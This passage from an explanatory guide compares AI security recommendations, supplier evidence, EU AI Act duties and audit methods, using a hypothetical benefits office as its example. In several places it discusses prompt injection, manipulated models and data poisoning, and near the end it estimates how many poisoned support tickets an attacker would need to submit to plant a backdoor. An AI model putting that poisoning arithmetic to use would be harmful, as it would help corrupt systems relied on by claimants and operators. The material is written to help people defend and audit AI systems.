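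But predictable software can still be wrong. If a programmer types an income limit of €1,050 instead of €1,500, the program will refuse every claimant whose income is between the two figures. A language model's mistakes would probably be more scattered. The office therefore doesn't need a person to approve every payment that D calculates, but somebody should approve each change to the rules and check unusually large payments. The table marks R9 as "in part" for this reason, though a strict reader could say that R9 doesn't apply at all.

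The office could also combine the designs, using the fixed rules to decide whether a claimant is entitled to help and a model only to explain the decision in plain language. A manipulated model might give a misleading explanation, but it couldn't approve a payment.

R27 guards against hidden instructions, so it doesn't apply to a form that doesn't use a model. If somebody types an instruction into an income field that expects a number, the form won't follow it. The form can still have an ordinary flaw, such as SQL injection, which secure development under R5 addresses.

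Three other recommendations sound as if they were only about AI, but keep some of their purpose in D:

- **R6:** A pickle file is just as dangerous if it contains a table of benefit rates instead of weights, so programmers shouldn't store the rates this way.
- **R12:** Without training, there is no training environment. Development, test and production should still be separate, so that a programmer who tries out a new income limit can't change the live one by accident.
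- **R20:** The rules file takes the place of the weights. An attacker needs to change only one number in it to make thousands of people eligible, and can see exactly which number to change. Staff can also read the file, however, so they are more likely to notice than if someone altered the weights of a neural network.

D can satisfy R15 for A, B and C, because the office can send claimants to the form if the model fails. D needs its own fallback for a power cut or a software fault, such as a telephone line, but this is ordinary continuity planning. A side channel can also exist without a model. If the page that refuses a claim is twice as long as the one that accepts it, someone watching the encrypted traffic may be able to guess the result.

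#### Models that nobody noticed

A supplier may describe a product as rule-based even though one of its components contains a model. Search that finds "help with rent" when somebody types "housing benefit" may use a neural network to compare meanings. Speech recognition and automatic translation usually depend on learned models. The office should ask whether any part of the product contains parameters learned from data. If so, it should reconsider, for that part, the recommendations that had seemed not to apply.

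D needs only an ordinary software bill of materials, without the G7 group's AI fields. NCSC-NZ's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) published* (2026) announces the current minimum contents for an ordinary one.

### What evidence to ask suppliers for

NCSC and CISA tell organisations to hold AI suppliers to the same standards as other software suppliers. The evidence the office can get depends on whether it has the model's files.

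| Question | B: hosted model | C: outside service |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the model, and from which earlier model? | Producer, version and origin | The same, in the supplier's component list |
| Is it the model we approved? | Hash or signature, which the office checks itself | Version number and notice of changes |
| Where do users' questions go? | The office can block all outgoing traffic | Description of data flows, storage and staff access |
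| Has anyone tested it? | Test results that the office can repeat | Independent audit report and permission for the office's own tests |
| How will the supplier fix a flaw? | Place where it publishes warnings and new versions | Deadline for fixes and early access to new versions |
| What happens if we leave? | The office keeps its copy, if the licence allows it | Return and deletion of data, with enough time to move |

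Several of these questions correspond to fields in the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's list. The producer field can list several companies, because one may have trained the original model and another may have fine-tuned it. The data-flow field includes outside services that the system contacts, for example to search the web. The office should ask about these services, since a claimant's question might reach a company that isn't named in the contract. Another field can link to documents on whether the supplier uses customers' data to improve the model and what the supplier logs.

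Suppliers can also document their defences. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) explains that the G7 elements include security controls against prompt injection. An entry that reads "input filter" is weak evidence by itself, so the office should ask which attacks the supplier tried and how many succeeded.

Much of this evidence consists of the supplier's own claims. In B, the office can check some of them by computing a hash, scanning the file and testing the model as often as it likes. In C, it depends more on independent auditors. An audit against BSI's two cloud catalogues would be useful because, as BSI explains, AIC4 covers development, testing, validation and operation. For public bodies, usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* also mentions a BSI catalogue for generative AI in administration, which is available only in German. The office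 should compare the date of any audit report with the date of the model version it will use.

#### Who does what after the contract starts?

NCSC and CISA want providers to tell customers which parts of security the customers are responsible for. They also want providers to supply audit logs at no extra charge, and to let customers evaluate changes to a model, for example through preview access or an interface with fixed versions. The office should put these points in the contract for C. Otherwise, the supplier could replace the model without warning, and the office's tests under R23 and R24 would not cover the new model answering its claimants.

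Fixing a flaw in a model can be harder than fixing one in ordinary software. Participants in an AI Summit exercise pointed out that an update can interfere with customers' own fine-tuning, according to ANSSI's summary. In A, the office might have to fine-tune the corrected model again and repeat its tests before using the fix. The participants also considered other solutions, such as strengthening the filters around the model, temporarily replacing the model, or making small changes to the weights and giving customers instructions. A supplier should be able to say which of these it would use, and how quickly.

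In its 2025 analysis, ANSSI also asks about the supplier's reputation and financial health. It asks whether the contract has a reversibility clause, which lets the customer take its data back, and whether the customer could do so in the time available. If the supplier also stores two terabytes of scanned documents for the office, downloading them at 100 megabits per second takes about 44 hours, so a clause that gives the office one day to leave would be too short. For critical systems, NCSC and CISA want organisations to be ready to switch to another solution if a supplier no longer meets their security criteria.

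### R34: no sensitive data in public AI services

In R34, ANSSI forbids professional use of generative AI tools on the Internet when it involves sensitive data. It compares sending text or documents to such a service with putting them in storage that belongs to the supplier. Besides classified information and protected research, the ban covers three kinds of data that nearly every organisation has:

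- personal data, such as contact details and private information;
- contractual, legal and financial data;
- passwords, access keys and other IT secrets.

ANSSI names ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepL and Perplexity as examples. DeepL is easy to overlook because a caseworker who uses it to translate a claimant's letter may not think of this as using AI. The office could therefore break R34 even if its own service is the fixed-rule form in D.

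Campus Cyber recommends blocking online AI tools on the organisation's network, training staff and offering a similar model in-house. Blocking goes further than R34, which restricts the data but not the tools. However, it doesn't stop a caseworker from photographing a letter with a personal phone. ANSSI and its partners warn that using such tools without the IT department's approval, which they call "shadow AI", can lead to leaks and breaches of regulations. Staff have less reason to look for another tool if the approved one does the job well.

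#### Does a business contract change the answer?

ANSSI gives two main reasons for R34. Most services collect the data users send and use it to improve their models, and customers don't control the service, so they can't be sure that the data stays confidential. ANSSI wrote this in 2024 about easily accessible tools. Suppose the benefits office instead signs a business contract for C, in which the supplier promises not to train on the office's data and to delete each question after 30 days.

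| Risk | What the contract can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier trains on claimants' questions | Forbid it | The office can hardly check |
| Another customer sees the questions | Require separation and an audit | A software fault can still mix them up |
| The supplier's staff read the questions | Limit who may read them and require logs | An employee may ignore the rules |
| An attacker breaks into the supplier | Require prompt notice and compensation | The attacker already has the data |

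If the supplier keeps its promise, the contract therefore largely addresses the concern about training. It does less to address the concern about control. Compensation may help the office pay for the consequences of a leak, but it can't make a claimant's medical history secret again. Deletion after 30 days limits how much an attacker can find, though one who stays unnoticed for a year can collect every question as it arrives.

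ANSSI's other recommendations don't rule out every outside host. Under R14, ANSSI accepts sensitive data in a public cloud if the provider has the SecNumCloud qualification, and the guide allows subcontracted training if the provider protects the data well enough. The important difference seems to be whether the customer has good evidence of the protection or only trusts the supplier. On this reading, a contract alone weakens the case for R34 only a little, but adding suitable hosting and an independent audit weakens it considerably. ANSSI doesn't state such an exception, and its wording is strict. NCSC and CISA are more flexible, asking for "appropriate controls" on data sent to outside services, such as making users log in and confirm before they send anything potentially sensitive.

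For the benefits office, the design of the service matters as much as the contract. Many claimants will describe their income, illness or divorce in a free-text box even if the office tells them not to. A filter could remove names and account numbers before the question leaves the office, but a description such as "widowed bus driver with five children" may still identify someone in a small town. It is safer to use C for general questions, such as which documents a claimant needs, and have claimants choose from a fixed menu instead of typing. The office can then handle individual cases with B or D on its own servers.

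### R35: regular reviews of access rights

R35 concerns third-party AI tools that connect to an organisation's mail, documents, source code or video meetings. ANSSI wants a review as soon as the organisation activates such a tool, because the default settings may give it too much access. It also wants regular reviews after that, for example every month, to make sure that product updates haven't changed what users can reach. The risk from updates also supports a review straight after each major one. If an update on 2 June opens all case files to the tool and the next monthly review is on 1 July, the files stay exposed for 29 days.

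A list of settings may not show the effect of a change, but a reviewer can test it by logging in as a new caseworker and asking the tool about a file that person shouldn't see. The same test works for the assistants in A and B, which R35 doesn't mention because they aren't outside tools.

Campus Cyber advises organisations to treat generative AI systems as privileged users and to log both their access and the reviews. It describes three ways to set their rights. Suppose a caseworker is responsible for 150 of the office's 20,000 case files, and may read them and approve payments:

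- The assistant can have an account of its own with limited rights. If that account needs to serve every caseworker, it may still have to read all 20,000 files.
- The assistant can take over the rights of the person who is using it. It then reaches only the 150 files, but it can also approve payments.
- A combination of the two can give the assistant the caseworker's rights up to a fixed limit, such as read-only access. It can then read the 150 files and approve nothing.

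The combination is the best choice for most offices, because a stolen or manipulated assistant can then do the least damage. When one AI system passes a request to another, Campus Cyber recommends also passing on the caseworker's access token, so that the second system checks that caseworker's rights. If the second system used its own account, a caseworker might be able to reach the other 19,850 files by asking through the first system.

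## Which requirements are binding, and how is compliance shown?

R35 is advice, so ANSSI can't fine the benefits office if it never reviews what its AI tools can access. The review becomes harder to skip when a standards body turns it into numbered requirements in a standard, a customer writes that standard into a contract, or a law imposes a similar duty.

Some general laws already apply to AI systems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) mentions that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and NIS 2 Directive on cybersecurity require technical and organisational security measures. If the company trains its assistant on tickets that contain customers' names, the GDPR requires it to protect those names, regardless of the AI-specific rules.

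### From a British code to a European standard

The 2023 NCSC and CISA guidelines have already led to a European standard. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) built on them and set out 13 principles. In April 2025, the European standards body ETSI based a technical specification on the code, which Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* describes as having 72 trackable items. The full European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), was adopted as EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025.

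The code and the standard divide the principles into five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Neither ANSSI's guidance nor that of NCSC and CISA has a separate phase for end of life, when an organisation has to delete data and settings securely.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standard. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists the Estonian version as valid from 31 December 2025. Adoption doesn't make a standard compulsory, but a customer can require it in a contract, which is probably the quickest way for the benefits office to make these measures binding on a supplier.

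#### "Shall" and "should"

In both documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The UK code is voluntary, but a company that claims to follow it must meet every requirement that applies to its role.

| Subject | Shall | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Document where it came from and how the model uses it | Record the web address and the time of collection |
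| Testing | Test the system before deployment | Use independent security testers |
| Logs | Record what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs for attacks and unexpected behaviour |
| Recovery | Adapt recovery plans to attacks on AI | Make sure a known good state can be restored |

The dividing line is sometimes too lenient. A company could meet the requirement on logs without anybody ever reading them.

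ETSI is stricter than ANSSI on isolating environments. ETSI says developers "shall" create dedicated environments for development and fine-tuning, whereas ANSSI says only that isolation "may involve" certain layers. ETSI also requires training data that isn't based on public sources to stay in those environments, so a company that trains a model on its old support tickets and leaves a copy of them on the production server would fail this requirement.

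The standard also allows an organisation to use a model that its supplier has documented poorly, but the organisation must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls to reduce it. It must also share the justification with users, which may discourage weak justifications.

Each principle lists the groups mainly responsible for it. "Developers" create or adapt a model or system, and "system operators" run it in their own infrastructure. The company that fine-tunes and runs its assistant is both. According to the UK government, an organisation that only uses third-party AI components is probably just a system operator and has to follow only the relevant parts of the code.

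### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems (Article 15) and for the most powerful general-purpose models (Article 55). Many ordinary uses, probably including the company's contract assistant, fall under neither article.

#### High-risk systems

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if it poses a significant risk to people in an area such as education, employment or law enforcement. The intended use matters more than the technology, so the company's assistant could become high-risk if the company started using it to rank job applicants. A benefits service is more likely to be high-risk if a model decides who is entitled to help than if it only explains a decision made by fixed rules.

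Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, output or performance. The provider needs technical measures to prevent, detect, respond to and, where appropriate, control attacks. As Nolte and colleagues note, the article lists data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause errors, and attacks on confidentiality. The article also lists "model flaws", a term with no established meaning in machine learning.

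Security measures must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and the remaining risk must be acceptable, but the law doesn't require perfect protection. Nolte and colleagues think this duty is slightly weaker than the one on accidental faults, against which a system must be "as resilient as possible", because a provider has more control over its own errors than over attackers.

One suggested way to identify vulnerabilities specific to AI is to imagine the system with fixed rules in place of the model. If the vulnerability disappears, it is specific to AI. In the benefits service, poisoned training data would count as specific to AI, but a default password on the database would not. The password still matters because the article also covers ordinary system vulnerabilities.

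Article 15 has two possible gaps. It requires technical solutions against attacks but doesn't mention organisational measures, such as having a second person approve each retraining. It also refers to "unauthorised third parties", so it may not cover a data specialist who poisons files they are allowed to edit.

Programs that only follow human-written rules are probably outside the AI Act, as they are outside the technical guides. The boundary may be less clear for older kinds of AI, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lists "expert and knowledge-based systems" among its categories for independent assessors. The benefits office should therefore get legal advice before assuming that a complicated rule-based program is exempt.

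#### The most powerful models

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The law presumes such a risk when training the model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The company doesn't take on this duty just by using the model in its assistant.

The official explanation of Article 55 names threats such as accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft of the model. It doesn't name poisoning, but Nolte and colleagues infer that the general term "cyberattacks" includes the attacks listed in Article 15. Providers must also run and document adversarial tests, in which testers attack the model.

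The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how to meet these duties. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the code's Safety and Security chapter requires providers to protect the model and its physical infrastructure throughout the model's life, and to address insider threats.

A sample framework by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, illustrates the measures involved, such as encrypting unreleased weights and limiting unmonitored access by employees. The security requirement doesn't apply to a model less capable than at least one open-weight model on the market, since a thief could download the better model instead. The framework's aims overlap with RAND's, but it is METR's example and not the text of the EU code.

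Signing the code is voluntary. For providers that sign, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code. Providers that don't sign must show compliance in another way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The US research centre CSET suggests that the code's Safety and Security chapter may also influence expectations outside Europe.

### Dates and penalties

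The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, partly because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. The standards were originally due by 30 April 2025.

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 55 for new general-purpose models with systemic risk | Since 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Article 15 for high-risk uses in areas such as employment | 2 December 2027 |
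| Article 15 for products and safety components | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were in use before these dates | 2 August 2030 |

If a private company puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the duties apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. Public authorities don't have this exemption, but they have until the last date to comply. An organisation that buys a high-risk system in 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 15, so the contract should include the security requirements.

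Fines for breaking either duty can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the limit is €60 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts, and the European Union has extended this rule to slightly larger firms, called small mid-caps. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would pay at most €3 million.

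The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises some AI systems directly, can also impose payments for each day that a company refuses an inspection or ignores an order. These payments are capped at 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover, so a company with an annual turnover of €365 million could owe up to €50,000 a day.

### China and the United States

China links its technical standard to permission to operate. Its 2023 interim measures require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public generative AI services that can influence opinion or mobilise people. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. The standard is recommended, as the "T" indicates, but a provider that has to file has a strong reason to follow it.

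The standard covers both security and content control. Its rules on the origin of training data and the protection of the model serve some of the same purposes as R4 and R20. Other rules restrict what a service may tell its users, including political content that the authorities forbid. A chatbot can refuse every forbidden question and still be easy to break into, so registration doesn't prove to a foreign customer that a service has good security.

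In the United States, NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, applies to federal agencies but is voluntary for most companies. In August 2025, NIST proposed control overlays for AI, which select and adapt controls from the catalogue for particular uses, such as running a generative model or an agent. An overlay could therefore become binding on a federal agency that adopts it as part of its security programme, while a private company could use it as a checklist.

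The draft Cyber AI Profile is less prescriptive. It groups desired outcomes under the headings of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and lets organisations choose the controls. Only part of it concerns the security of AI systems, because it also covers using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI.

### How a provider shows compliance

For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider assesses its own system. The European Union's list of categories for independent assessors covers certain products and only one of these uses, biometric systems, such as software that recognises faces or emotions. A provider of software that ranks job applicants would normally declare its own compliance, and an authority might check it later.

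The easiest way to support such a declaration will be to follow a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has accepted for a particular law. Authorities then presume that the provider meets the duties the standard covers. A certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act can also create this presumption for the parts of Article 15 it covers. EVS lists no EU directive or regulation under EN 304 223, so following that standard is useful evidence of compliance with Article 15 but doesn't create a presumption.

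In the meantime, providers can use non-binding guides such as the one by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor. Assessors of EN 304 223 also need a common method. The standard's accompanying document on conformity assessment was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

#### What an assessor would ask about poisoned data

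Suppose an assessor examines how the company protected its 10,000 support tickets and its public dataset against poisoning. The evidence needed depends on the instrument. Where the instrument's text doesn't list any evidence, the table gives a reasonable interpretation.

| Instrument | What the assessor would ask for |
|---|---|
| ANSSI's guide | A map of outside data sources, an assessment of their trustworthiness (R4) and records of integrity checks (R19) |
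| UK code and EN 304 223 | Records of the public data's origin, and proof that staff checked and cleaned the data again after each revision based on user feedback |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Technical measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning, with reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Results of adversarial tests and evidence of general protection against cyberattacks |
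| China's standard | Records of data sources and results of checks on the data, with security and forbidden content reported separately |
| NIST's catalogue | Evidence for its general controls on the integrity and provenance of information and components |

ETSI recommends that developers record the web address and collection time of the pages they train on, because they are likely to discover poisoning only after training, if at all. Suppose a website announces that an attacker altered one of its pages between 3 and 5 May. If a company's record shows that it copied the page on 4 May, it knows that it may have trained on poisoned text. If it copied the page on 2 May, it can rule out this attack.

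Article 15 is the hardest requirement in the table to assess because it does not quantify "appropriate". The law requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for robustness and accuracy, and Nolte and colleagues want standards to define the required levels. Until standards do so, two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same filter is good enough.

### Do documents prove that a system is secure?

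The company could produce nearly everything in the table and still have 50 poisoned tickets in its training data. Its source map would correctly list the support form, the hashes would match, and someone would have signed a record that staff had cleaned the data. These documents show that the company followed a process, but they don't show whether it removed the poisoned tickets.

Auditors can reply that they don't have to rely on documents. They can test the controls, ideally on a separate copy of the system:

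- The auditor changes one letter in a ticket after staff have recorded the file's hash, then starts a training run. The run should stop.
- The auditor logs in with an ordinary employee's account and tries to edit the prepared dataset. The system should refuse.
- The auditor sends 60 specially marked tickets through the support form and counts how many reach the dataset.

The first two tests have a clear right answer. The company can use the third to estimate how many tickets an attacker would have to send. If 15 of the 60 tickets get through, an attacker with similar tickets would have to send about 200 to place 50 in the dataset, and 50 is roughly the number at which the fine-tuning attacks by Souly and colleagues began to work reliably. With a limit of five tickets per account, that attacker would need 40 accounts.

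However, the result depends on which kinds of poison the auditor thinks to try. A filter that catches strange phrases may miss poison written as ordinary customer complaints. Testing is therefore much better evidence that access controls and integrity checks work than that the finished model has no backdoor. An auditor who finds nothing should report which kinds of poison they tried, just as prompt injection testers should report which attacks they tried.

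ETSI (2026) considers traditional point-in-time audits insufficient for AI systems that change through updates and retraining, and has published a separate specification, TS 104 008, for continuous assessment. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* explains that this method repeatedly measures the live system and collects evidence automatically, so auditors don't depend on months-old documents.

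This would help the company if it retrains its model every month, but only if it measures the right things. Confirming every hour that the hash check ran would produce a lot of evidence about the check but none about the tickets. Sending a few new marked tickets before each retraining would be more informative.

### Enforcement so far

Neither the UK code nor EN 304 223 is law, so nobody can be fined for not following them. If a supplier promised in a contract to follow the standard and didn't, the customer could claim for breach of contract. Such disputes often stay private, so outsiders may learn little from them about how well companies comply.

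No authority can fine a company for breaching Article 15 before the duty applies in December 2027. The Commission has had powers to enforce Article 55 only since August 2026. These include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, which further limits the number of early cases.

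Future decisions about AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly should be easier to follow, because the European Union requires the office to publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, including company names and any penalties. These could give companies their first practical examples of what the Commission considers adequate security. The office has five years to act after a breach, or after a continuing breach ends, so a company should keep its training records for at least that long.
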